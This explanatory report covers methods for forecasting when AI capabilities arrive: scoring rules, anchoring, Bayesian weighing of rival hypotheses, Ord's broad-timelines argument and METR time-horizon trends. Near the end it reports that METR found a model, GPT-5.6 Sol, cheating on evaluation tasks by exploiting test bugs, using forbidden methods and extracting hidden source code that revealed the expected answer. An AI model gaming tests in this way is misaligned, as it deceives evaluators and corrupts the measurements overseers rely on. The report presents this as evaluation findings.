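# Forecasting when AI capabilities will arrive, and keeping one lead forecast from dominating

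## What a timeline forecast is and what anchoring means

An AI timeline forecast estimates when artificial intelligence will first reach a defined level of capability, such as writing software without human help or doing every task that human workers do. Forecasters extrapolate measured trends, build mathematical models of AI progress, survey experts and run contests on what will happen by a given date. Governments, funders and AI companies use these forecasts to plan, but the forecasts disagree. In early 2026, the crowd forecast on Metaculus, a website where volunteers predict future events, was about 2033 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work. The latest large survey of AI researchers at that time gave 2047 for a related capability. Both figures appear in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma,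 Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND.

Forecasters also read one another's forecasts. Once a date becomes well known, later estimates may drift towards it, or people may come to treat the explanation behind it as the only one worth testing. Writers on forecasting call both effects anchoring. To counter them, some propose writing down rival explanations and testing each against the evidence. Whether such procedures give better forecasts than an expert's own judgement is an empirical question, and answering it requires precise definitions.

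### A probability for every date

A timeline forecast is a probability distribution over the date when a defined AI capability, called the milestone, will first exist.

| Milestone first arrives in | Probability | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 15% | 25% |
| 2029 | 10% | 35% |
| 2030 | 8% | 43% |
| 2031 | 7% | 50% |
| 2032–2040 | 25% | 75% |
| 2041–2055 | 15% | 90% |
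| after 2055, or never | 10% | 100% |

The mode, the most likely single year, is 2028. But this forecaster gives the milestone only a 25% chance of arriving by the end of that year, so they should not be surprised if 2028 passes without it. The median, the date that splits the probability in half, is the end of 2031. The 10th percentile is the end of 2027 and the 90th is the end of 2055, so the middle 80% of the distribution spans 28 years.

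The mode is the least robust of these numbers because it depends on the length of the periods. If we group the same probabilities by decade and spread the 2032–2040 share evenly across those years, the 2030s become the most likely period, at about 37%, compared with 35% for the rest of the 2020s.

The long tail to the right is typical, because a milestone cannot arrive in the past but many things can delay it. A commenter on an online essay about timelines compared this to planning a project. The planned steps add up to four months, but an honest estimate is six, because something unplanned usually goes wrong even though each particular mishap is unlikely. The tail also makes the mean a poor summary. When Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, asked experts for the year by which human-level AI would be 50% likely, one group's median answer was 2048 and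 its mean was 2092. Respondents could pick any year up to 5000, so a few very late answers made the mean decades later than the median.

*Broad Timelines* (Toby Ord, 2026) examines a probability distribution from Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, who is known for forecasting early dates. For AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, Kokotajlo's mode was 2028, with a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord, a philosopher, objects to condensing this into "four years", which most listeners would take to mean between three and five. The distribution gives a 28% chance of arrival in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later than that. A government that prepared only for the most likely term would therefore cover about a third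 of the probability.

Two people with the same distribution can also seem to disagree, because one stresses that the world might change within a few years and the other that it will probably take longer. Ord suspects that much of the public argument about timelines is of this kind. He recommends that most people hold broad distributions, since well-informed experts have disagreed for years. Another commenter accepted broad distributions but disagreed about how to act on them, arguing that work aimed at early arrival has more leverage and so deserves more than its share of effort.

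Confusing different summary statistics leads to errors. Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, said on the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team saw 2027 as close to the most likely year, or mode. Kokotajlo's median at publication was already 2028. Several newspapers later compared the old mode with a newer median-type figure and reported a delay, a mistake the AI Futures Project corrected in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Part of the reported delay came only from the change of statistic. The project also warns that the date its model gives when every input is set to its median can differ a good deal from the median date across many runs with randomly drawn inputs.

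### Fixing the milestone

Two distributions are comparable only if they concern the same milestone. In the survey behind the 2047 figure, the median for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, came 69 years before the median for full automation of labour, as Sarma and colleagues report. They attribute much, though not all, of the disagreement over timelines to definitions. Their own review shows how easily a definition slips. It glosses HLMI in one place as machines outperforming humans at every task, and in another as machines able to carry out most human professions as well as a typical person, which is a much lower bar. (Language models drafted most of the text, and the researchers checked and revised it.)

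A forecaster must also say which stage of a technology the date refers to. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists (probably inside the company that built it), when it is widely deployed, and when it measurably affects the economy. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 may both be right.

Precise milestones have drawbacks, however. Forecasting sites need questions that someone can settle, which narrows the target, and Sarma and colleagues think this probably makes the sites' dates earlier. When a reader complained that Ord's own milestone, AI capable of dramatic changes to civilisation, was too vague to settle, Ord answered that precise substitutes draw attention to the wrong things. If the milestone is the automation of 99% of fully remote jobs, the date can depend on the last 1%, perhaps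 jobs that only a human may legally do, which have little bearing on the deadline for making AI safe. A vague milestone may be the one that matters for planning, but nobody can score a forecast of it, and scoring is the only direct way to find out whether a forecasting method works.

### Calibration, accuracy and coherence

As defined in Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), a forecaster is well calibrated if, over the long run, the share of correct answers matches the probability assigned to them. For example, about 30% of the events given a 30% probability should happen. Accuracy is how close each probability comes to the actual outcome.

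Coherence concerns only whether a person's probabilities fit together. Someone who gives 30% to arrival before 2030, 40% to the 2030s and 50% to later or never has assigned 120% in total, so at least one of those numbers must be wrong whatever happens. In *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, Mandel (2015) counted judgements as more coherent when they came closer to adding up properly and to obeying Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence. A coherent forecaster can still be badly wrong, for example by giving 95% to one outcome and 5% to the other when the second one happens.

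The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, after a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau. For yes/no questions it is the mean squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, coded 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (1/*n*) × Σ(*p* − *o*)²

A Brier score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) defines the original version, which adds the error on "rain" to the error on "no rain". Its scores are therefore exactly double, running from 0 to 2.

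Suppose two forecasters answer five invented questions, two of which turn out "yes".

| Question | Outcome | A states | A's squared error | B states | B's squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | yes | 40% | 0.36 | 80% | 0.04 |
| 2 | no | 40% | 0.16 | 20% | 0.04 |
| 3 | no | 40% | 0.16 | 20% | 0.04 |
| 4 | yes | 40% | 0.36 | 80% | 0.04 |
| 5 | no | 40% | 0.16 | 20% | 0.04 |
| Brier score | | | 0.24 | | 0.04 |

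Forecaster A is perfectly calibrated on this set, having given every event a 40% chance when two in five happened. But A's forecasts don't distinguish the events that happened from those that didn't. B was too cautious, since everything B rated at 80% happened and nothing B rated at 20% did. B is therefore worse calibrated than A but far more accurate.

The arithmetic behind this is exact. A Brier score equals the calibration error, minus a term for how well the forecaster separates the events that happen from those that do not, plus a term that depends only on how often events happen. That last term is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 for both forecasters. A has no calibration error and no separation, which leaves 0.24. B has a calibration error of 0.04 and a separation of 0.24, which leaves 0.04. (Five questions are of course far too few to measure anyone's calibration; real tests need many more.)

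Brier made the same point with weather. In his example of ten forecasts, it rained three times. A forecaster who said 30% every day would have scored 0.42 on his doubled scale, against 0.19 for the actual forecasts. He added that a match between stated and observed frequencies doesn't show that forecasts are useful, because the most useful ones are near 0 or 100%.

Stating a probability that the forecaster doesn't believe does not help either. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability *q* but states *p*, the expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. If B had answered only 0% or 100% and got one question wrong, B's score would have been 0.20, barely better than A's. With two wrong answers, it would have been 0.40.

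In principle, a timeline forecast can be tested the same way. The distribution in the first table gives a 25% chance that the milestone will exist by the end of 2028 and a 75% chance by the end of 2040. But these probabilities all concern the same event, so they are not separate tests, and for AGI that event has not happened. As Sarma and colleagues point out, there are no resolved AGI forecasts to score, and good calibration on short, well-specified questions may not carry over to long, vague ones.

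### Two meanings of anchoring

A lead forecast is the date or hypothesis that a forecaster or a community treats as its main expectation. An alternative hypothesis is a rival account of how AI progress will go, which implies different dates. For example, the early peak in the invented table might be based on the idea that AI systems will soon speed up AI research, and the long tail on the idea that current methods will stall until someone finds new ones. Anchoring on the lead forecast can mean two things.

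In experimental psychology, anchoring means that a person's estimate is pulled toward a number they saw first. An experimenter might ask one group whether a milestone will arrive before or after 2030, ask another whether it will arrive before or after 2060, and then ask everyone for a best guess. If the first group's guesses average 2038 and the second group's average 2050, the anchoring index is the 12 years between those averages divided by the 30 years between the starting numbers, or 0.4. An index of 0 would mean that the starting number made no difference, and an index of 1 would mean that the average guesses were as far apart as the starting numbers.

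This pull is a mistake only when it is stronger than the information in the number justifies. An arbitrary year in an experiment carries no information, so any movement towards it is an error. But a careful forecaster's date is evidence, and moving towards it may be quite reasonable, which makes anchoring hard to prove outside a laboratory. Forecasters do worry about it. One commenter on Ord's essay reports stating probabilities closer to their own view, giving less weight to other experts, to avoid "deference cascades", in which people copy estimates that were themselves partly copied.

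The other meaning of anchoring is fixation on a favoured hypothesis. A person looks mainly for evidence that fits it and reads ambiguous evidence as support. Psychologists more often call this confirmation bias. Sarma and colleagues use "anchoring" in roughly this sense when they praise forecasters who, in late 2025, postponed their dates for updating "rather than anchoring to prior positions". They mean a failure to revise, which need not involve an outside number.

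A well-known AI scenario can cause both problems because it supplies a year and a story together, but the remedies differ. Forecasters can try to reduce the pull of a number by writing down their own estimate before looking at anyone else's, or by thinking of reasons why the number may be too early or too late. Averaging many estimates cancels errors that differ from person to person, but not an error that everyone picked up from the same headline. The standard advice for avoiding fixation on a hypothesis is to list alternatives and check the evidence against each, as analysts do in the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). An analyst could fill in an ACH table fairly and still start from 2027 when asked for a date, so a successful trial of one kind of remedy is weak evidence about the other.

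### What counts as help, and what kinds of evidence there are

Unaided judgement is an estimate an expert makes without a prescribed procedure, however well they know the subject. A structured technique is a prescribed procedure for reaching a judgement, such as listing hypotheses and scoring evidence against each. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared the two by giving a probability task to analysts from the same cohort. Some had recently been trained in analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) and used it on the task, while the others worked without it. Testing the same people before and after training would be a weaker design, because practice alone might improve their answers.

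Evidence on whether such techniques help with AI timelines comes from seven places, and most of it is indirect:

- Probability theory shows how far a piece of evidence should shift belief between hypotheses, once someone has supplied the starting probabilities.
- Trends and models show which dates follow from stated assumptions.
- Surveys show what experts believe and how much the wording of a question changes their answers, though not whether they are right.
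- Resolved forecasts show how close people came on questions that already have answers, which so far means short-range ones.
- The history of a single lead forecast can show how it spread and how its authors revised it, but without a comparison case it cannot settle why.
- Laboratory experiments can isolate a cause such as a starting number, usually on small tasks with known answers.
- Randomised trials assign people to a technique or to unaided judgement by chance, and so can show whether the technique itself made the difference, at least for the people and questions in the trial.

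## How probability theory weighs a lead forecast against its rivals

A critic who says a forecaster is anchored needs a standard for how much the forecaster should have revised the forecast, and probability theory provides one. The related practical advice, to keep considering several explanations at once, comes from scientists who worried about how researchers become attached to their own theories.

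### One theory or several

The geologist T. C. Chamberlin, in *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses* (1890), described how a researcher explains something too early, holds the explanation tentatively, then adopts it, and finally lets it direct the whole investigation. He compared such researchers to doting parents. They unintentionally pick out the facts that suit the theory and overlook the rest. Reaching a conclusion slowly doesn't prevent this bias if the search was one-sided. Chamberlin's remedy was to work out every reasonable explanation from the start, so that none becomes the favourite.

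Chamberlin's example was the basins of the Great Lakes. Some geologists thought they were old river valleys with blocked outlets, others that glaciers had dug them out, and others that the earth's crust had sagged. Chamberlin thought all three causes had played a part, and that the problem was to find out how much each had contributed.

AI progress may be similar, since AI systems could speed up research while a shortage of chips slows it down. The arithmetic below works only if exactly one hypothesis is true, so forecasters have to write each hypothesis as a complete account, such as "AI speeds up research and chips don't hold it back" or "AI speeds up research but chips hold it back."

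In *Strong Inference*, the biophysicist John Platt (1964) combined Chamberlin's method with experiments designed to rule hypotheses out. A scientist lists the alternatives, devises an experiment in which each possible result would exclude at least one of them, runs it, and repeats the process with those that remain. For example, Matthew Meselson and Franklin Stahl used labelled DNA to test whether its two strands stay together when a cell divides, and showed that they separate. Platt credited this routine with the rapid progress of molecular biology and high-energy physics. But he selected successes as his evidence and did not compare them with laboratories that followed the same routine and made no progress. Critics have also accused him of idealising those fields.

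Platt considered any conclusion insecure unless it ruled a hypothesis out. AI forecasters can rarely rule one out, because a fast year can come just before a slowdown and a slow year just before an acceleration. They need a way to handle evidence that only favours one hypothesis over another. In *Revisiting Chamberlin*, Elliott and Brook (2007) link Chamberlin's method to model selection, in which statisticians compare the support for several models instead of testing one against a default. Bayes' rule makes a similar comparison using probabilities.

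### Bayes' rule and the mixture forecast

Suppose exactly one of the hypotheses H₁, H₂, H₃ and so on is true, and a forecaster gives each a weight, meaning the probability that it is the true one. After evidence E arrives, the new weight of hypothesis *i* is:

P(Hᵢ | E) = P(Hᵢ) × P(E | Hᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ [P(Hⱼ) × P(E | Hⱼ)]

The likelihood, P(E | Hᵢ), is how probable the evidence would be if Hᵢ were true. The forecaster multiplies each hypothesis's weight by its likelihood, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Only the ratios between likelihoods matter, so an observation that fits the lead hypothesis perfectly gives it no support if it fits the rivals equally well.

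The forecast itself is a mixture, an average of what each hypothesis implies, weighted by how probable the hypothesis is:

P(event) = Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) × P(event | Hᵢ)

In an invented example, the event is a milestone arriving by a given year, and the evidence is AI systems halving the time a leading company needs to develop its next model.

| Hypothesis | Starting weight | Chance of the milestone | Likelihood of the evidence | Weight × likelihood | New weight |
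| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recent trend continues (the lead) | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| AI speeds up its own development | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.63 |
| Slowdown | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Total | 1 | | | 0.19 | 1 |

Before the evidence, the mixture is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.50. The lead hypothesis alone also gives 0.50, so listing the rivals seems to have been a waste of time. Then the evidence arrives. It was six times as likely under "AI speeds up its own development" as under the lead, so that hypothesis goes from a third of the lead's weight to twice its weight, and the mixture rises to about 0.73. (This assumes that the evidence changes only the weights, and not the chance of the milestone within each hypothesis.)

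A forecaster who kept only the lead stays at 0.50. Their single hypothesis still has a weight of 1 after multiplying and rescaling. They should have given what they saw only a 10% chance, but they have no other hypothesis to shift weight to.

The log score shows how considering the rivals affects accuracy. It is the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, so 0 is perfect and more negative is worse. Unlike the Brier score, it has no limit on how bad a score can be, and giving 0% to something that happens scores minus infinity. If the milestone arrives, the forecaster with three hypotheses scores −0.31 and the forecaster with one scores −0.69. If it does not arrive, the forecaster with three scores −1.32, which is worse than the other's −0.69. But if 0.73 is the right probability, the forecaster with three hypotheses will average −0.58, still better than −0.69.

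The result depends on the likelihoods, which somebody has to supply. If the evidence had a 0.2 chance under "AI speeds up its own development" instead of 0.6, the mixture would rise only to 0.61. Two forecasters can both apply Bayes' rule correctly and still disagree because they assign the evidence different likelihoods.

### When another forecast deserves weight

Giving the lead hypothesis a weight of 0.6 is not in itself a bias, and is probably justified if the trend behind it has held for years.

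How far a forecaster should move towards someone else's date depends on how reliable each estimate is. Suppose the forecaster's own analysis points to 2040, with a typical error (standard deviation) of eight years, and someone with a better record predicts 2030, with a typical error of four. If the errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped, the best combination weights each date by one over the square of its error. The weights are then 1/64 and 1/16, a ratio of one to four, and the combined forecast is 2032. The forecaster is right to move eight of the ten years towards the other date, though an observer who saw only the movement might call it severe anchoring.

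Agreement is weaker evidence when forecasters have copied each other. Suppose a forecaster who estimates 2040 hears from five equally reliable colleagues, who all say 2030. If all six worked independently, the average is about 2032. If four of the colleagues copied the fifth, there are only two independent estimates, and the average is 2035. The six forecasts look the same in both cases, but the cases are much easier to tell apart if forecasters publish the estimates they reached before consulting anyone else.

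### The hypothesis nobody listed

Bayes' rule rescales the weights to add up to 1 whether or not the true forecast is on the list. Platt cites the philosopher Karl Popper's point that science never proves a theory, because a later alternative may be as good or better. The invented example has the same problem, since a forecast missing from its list could be as good as those on it or better.

Suppose the forecaster had missed a fourth hypothesis, that AI speeds up the engineering but slow experiments or scarce chips then hold up progress. It also predicts a shorter development time, with a likelihood of 0.7, but gives the milestone only a 0.2 chance. If its starting weight should have been 0.1, with the other weights shrunk proportionally, the mixture should have started at 0.47 and risen to 0.58. With only three hypotheses, the forecaster reached 0.73 because they credited all the evidence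 for the missing hypothesis to the most similar one on the list.

Even if the list is incomplete, comparisons within it still hold, so "AI speeds up its own development" still ends up with twice the weight of the lead. But the absolute weights can't be trusted, and the forecast depends on them.

Forecasters can set aside some weight for "something else", but to apply Bayes' rule they need to know how likely the evidence was under "something else", and nobody can say. Evidence that was improbable under every hypothesis on the list can be a warning sign that the list is incomplete. But any sufficiently detailed observation is improbable under every hypothesis, so such evidence is a warning only if someone can think of a plausible account that would have made it much less surprising.

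### Reading bias from revisions

Forecasters leave a record when they revise their forecasts, and others can check that record against limits set by probability theory, even though they can't check the likelihoods in a forecaster's head.

Before learning about the development time, the forecaster with three hypotheses thought there was a 19% chance that it would halve. If it does, the forecast rises from 0.50 to 0.73. If it does not, the same calculation lowers the forecast to about 0.45. A fall is about four times as likely as a rise but much smaller, so the average change, weighted by these chances, is exactly zero.

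For anyone who follows Bayes' rule, the expected value of tomorrow's probability is today's probability. This is called the martingale property. A forecaster who expects their probability to be higher next month, on average, should raise it now.

Anchored forecasters break this rule by moving only part of the way the evidence warrants and making up the rest later, so one upward revision tends to follow another. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, looked for this pattern in forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices. Successive revisions were positively correlated in 50 of his 51 tests. *Martingale Score* (2025) applies the same idea to language models by checking whether a model's starting belief predicts how that belief then changes. The model is becoming entrenched if beliefs that start high tend to rise and those that start low tend to fall.

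Forecasters usually publish medians for AI timelines, but the martingale property does not apply to medians. In the invented distribution in the report's first table, the median is the end of 2031 and the milestone has a 10% chance of arriving in 2027. If 2027 passes without the milestone and the forecaster learns nothing else, the median moves to late 2033. If the milestone does arrive in 2027, it comes about four and a half years before the old median. On average, the median therefore moves more than a year later, even if the forecaster makes no mistakes. The martingale property does apply to the probability of arrival by the end of 2031. That probability falls from 50% to 44% if the milestone does not arrive in 2027 and rises to 100% if it does. Weighted by their chances, these two outcomes average 50%.

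So a median that keeps moving later is weak evidence of bias. A long run of moves towards earlier dates is more suspicious. *Broad Timelines* cites a graph showing that the average Metaculus forecast for AGI shortened from about 50 years away to about 5 within five years. Forecasters may have under-reacted to new evidence, or a series of developments may really have been surprising, and we can't tell which from a single forecasting question.

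### Too much movement or too little

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, used the martingale property to build a test of how much people change their minds overall. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in someone's probability. Uncertainty is *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For anyone who follows Bayes' rule, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

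Their example is the probability that two tosses of a fair coin both come up heads. It starts at 25%, so the initial uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, which falls to zero by the second toss. The table adds an invented forecaster who under-reacts, moving only 40% of the way to the correct probability after the first toss, but who accepts the final result.

| Tosses | Chance | Rational probabilities | Movement | Under-reactor's probabilities | Movement |
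| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heads, heads | 1/4 | 25%, 50%, 100% | 0.3125 | 25%, 35%, 100% | 0.4325 |
| Heads, tails | 1/4 | 25%, 50%, 0% | 0.3125 | 25%, 35%, 0% | 0.1325 |
| Tails first | 1/2 | 25%, 0%, 0% | 0.0625 | 25%, 15%, 0% | 0.0325 |
| Average | | | 0.1875 | | 0.1575 |

The rational forecaster's movement matches the initial uncertainty, and the under-reactor's is 16% lower. Augenblick and Rabin model confirmation bias as giving too much weight to prior beliefs. In their model, the beliefs of people with a strong enough bias also move too little, and the beliefs of people who overreact to news or forget what they knew before move too much.

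Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 volunteers who had forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found 20% too much movement. Anchoring on an old forecast would produce the opposite. The organisers paid the volunteers for taking part rather than for accuracy, so some of the excess could be carelessness. But Augenblick and Rabin calculate that to explain the excess, random error would have to be about 13 percentage points for forecasts near 50%, which they consider implausible. Volunteers whose forecasts moved too much in the first half of a year also tended to move them too much in the second.

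Nordhaus found too little movement, and Augenblick and Rabin found too much. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) offer a way to reconcile such results. In an experiment and in market prices, they found overreaction to weak signals and underreaction to strong ones. If AI forecasters do the same, they may revise their forecasts too much with every new model and still too little when something important happens. Telling them to update more would then improve their response to important events but worsen their overreaction to new models.

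It would be hard to show with the movement test that an AI forecaster is anchored. The test cannot detect a mistake in an update that starts from exactly 50%, as in the example with three hypotheses. It also cannot show from one question that someone updates too slowly, because a person who doubts that a milestone will arrive by a deadline should grow only slightly more doubtful with each month that passes without it, and those small steps add up to very little movement. In Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, the test detected a forecaster with confirmation bias 38% of the time with 10 questions, 76% with 30 and almost always with 100. Few AI forecasters have answered 100 comparable questions, and the same news would move many of the answers together.

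### The case for broad timelines

Nobody can yet usefully run these tests on AGI dates, so forecasters have to decide how confident to be without them. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord advises holding a broad distribution, mainly because experts disagree.

Ord says that when true peers disagree, the other person is right about half the time. Someone who holds a narrow range of dates must instead believe that equally well-informed people who disagree with them are rarely right. The experts also come from different fields, and no single person is in a good position to judge all their evidence.

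Ord adds that the experts' own distributions are wide. In 2023 the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil each gave a distribution for when AI could replace people in 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but the curves overlapped a good deal, and Ord thinks a mixture of the three would be a respectable forecast. Combining them this way applies the mixture formula to experts instead of hypotheses. Kokotajlo has since moved his dates later, and Erdil has moved his earlier. Ord's own median for AI powerful enough to transform civilisation is 2038, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years away.

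The argument depends on the forecasters being peers. If one forecaster has a much better method, weighting all the forecasts equally loses accuracy. One commenter, who gave a 50% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within five years, said that deferring to other experts hardly changed this view, but conceded that it made their distribution a bit wider and its median later, which is the direction Ord recommends.

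A broad distribution also does not replace a list of alternatives. In the worked example, both forecasters began at 0.50, but only the one with rival hypotheses could learn from what happened next. Someone could widen a lead forecast in both directions out of modesty and still not know which observations should change it.

Most of the other objections concern what to do with a broad distribution. Ord warns governments against using uncertainty as an excuse to pick a convenient date. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't plan as if it won't. Ord also defends slow projects. He gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within five years, so a book that needs five years to have an effect keeps about 80% of its value.

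The commenter with the early dates wanted extra effort for early arrival, arguing that planners can be more specific about a world that has changed less and that early arrival is more dangerous. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (80,000 Hours, 2026) summarises a later interview in which Ord answered a similar argument. He accepts that early-arrival work has advantages, but he says a five-year project that loses half its expected value is still the better choice if it would otherwise achieve ten times as much. He wants people to specialise, with some preparing for early arrival and others for late.

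Another commenter disputed Ord's claim that people who work on AI risk already hedge strongly against early arrival. The commenter argued that many of them study problems other than alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) without asking how anyone would solve those problems if AI came soon.

Distributions are also hard to explain. A reader who found the essay persuasive said that most of his friends would need an hour of explanation. When someone suggested giving the 25th percentile, the median and the 75th percentile, the same reader thought this would confuse more than 90% of people even further. Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out arrival before 2030 and think it will probably happen before 2040. He fears that if people hear a single year instead, and that year passes uneventfully, they will dismiss everyone who mentioned it.

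## Forecasts from trends and models

To weigh rival hypotheses, a forecaster first needs to know which dates each one implies. The quickest way to find out is to measure how fast AI has been improving and extend the trend. More elaborate models represent the causes of improvement, such as more computing power, better algorithms and the help AI systems give to AI researchers. Both methods depend on assumptions that can move the date by years.

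### Measuring a time horizon

Many forecasters start from a trend published by METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) ranked tasks by how long they take a skilled person and estimated the length of task that each AI model could complete with a 50% success rate.

The researchers began with 170 tasks that a computer could mark, mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, which takes about three seconds, is to pick out a particular type of file from four names. One of the longest, at eight hours, is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

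The researchers timed professionals with about five years' experience on most of the tasks. They defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. For 21 tasks without human times, they estimated the length themselves.

Each AI model then attempted each task about eight times. Models usually succeed on short tasks and fail on long ones, so Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to each model's results. It falls smoothly from 100% towards 0% as tasks get longer:

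P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the length of the task and β sets how steeply the curve falls. The time horizon, *h*, is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. If *h* is one hour and β is 1, the model should complete half of one-hour tasks, 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. In practice the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β of about 0.8 to 1.

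Finally, they plotted the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. The horizon rose from two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for its o3 in 2025. It doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is about two doublings. If the trend holds, the success rate on tasks that a model completes half the time today will rise to 80% in about 14 months.

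Despite its name, a "time horizon" measures the difficulty of a task, which an AI system usually finishes much faster than a person would. A system with a two-hour horizon may reliably complete some two-hour tasks and reliably fail others, rather than having an even chance on each. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 has a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

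### From a trend to a date

If the horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate, the date when it reaches a chosen length is:

date = *t*₀ + *D* × log₂(*H*\*/*H*₀)

The starting date *t*₀ is when the latest model came out, *H*₀ is that model's horizon, *H*\* is the target horizon and *D* is the doubling time. The logarithm is the number of doublings needed to get from *H*₀ to *H*\*.

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. Kwa and colleagues chose a target of 167 hours, one month of human work, partly because new employees often become useful after about a month. Going from 12 hours to 167 takes 3.8 doublings, and going from 12 to 2,000 hours, about a year of work, takes 7.4.

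| Doubling time | Work-month (167 hours) | Work-year (2,000 hours) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 89 days | January 2027 | November 2027 |
| Four months | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 207 days | April 2028 | April 2030 |

The choice of doubling time moves the first date by 15 months and the second by 29, because the error accumulates with every doubling. An error in the starting horizon matters less for distant targets. If the true starting horizon is half the measured one, every date moves later by one doubling time.

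There is a case for each of the three doubling times. The slowest comes from the original paper and covers six years. The fastest comes from Time Horizon 1.1, a revised set of tasks that METR (2026) introduced in January. On that set, the doubling time was 196 days since 2019 (with the old estimates for the earliest models), 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The middle one comes from *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), in which Kokotajlo estimates the current doubling time at four months and Lifland at four and a half.

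The recent speed-up depends partly on which tasks METR used. With the old tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. The new tasks lowered the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks are an improvement but says they probably measure a slightly different trend.

Even a correctly measured speed-up might not last. *METR Time Horizons*, an online commentary on the new figures, predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts) takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping to develop them. Picking a row of the table therefore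 means choosing between hypotheses about what drives progress, even for someone who describes it as just extending the line.

### An uncertain starting point

The figure of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 is uncertain. In March 2026, METR (2026) published an analysis of how much the estimates depend on statistical choices. Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowers the horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because Opus 4.6 did very well on a few public machine-learning tasks. (Anthropic said it had not trained on them.) With a four-month doubling time, the lower figure makes every date in the table about three months later.

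Failures on very easy tasks can also raise a model's estimated horizon. They flatten the fitted curve, which increases the task length at which the predicted success rate is 50%. If Opus 4.6 had succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, which would be better than its actual record, its estimated horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to 9. Other reasonable curves reduce the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 35%.

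The tasks are the largest source of uncertainty in the analysis. METR had about 230, none longer than 30 hours, and had measured human times for only five of the 31 that take eight hours or more. When METR added the model Claude Mythos Preview to its results in May 2026, it warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The work-month target is ten times that, so METR could not have used those tasks to confirm that a model had reached it.

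An evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR (2026) shows how much the starting point can vary. The model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the instructions ruled out. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways. The last column applies a four-month doubling time from late June 2026, when METR published the results.

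| Treatment of cheating | Horizon | 95% interval | Work-month date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | October 2027 |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | November 2026 |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not stated | already passed |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. Even in the first row, which follows METR's standard practice, the ends of the interval are three doublings apart, which is a year of progress at this pace.

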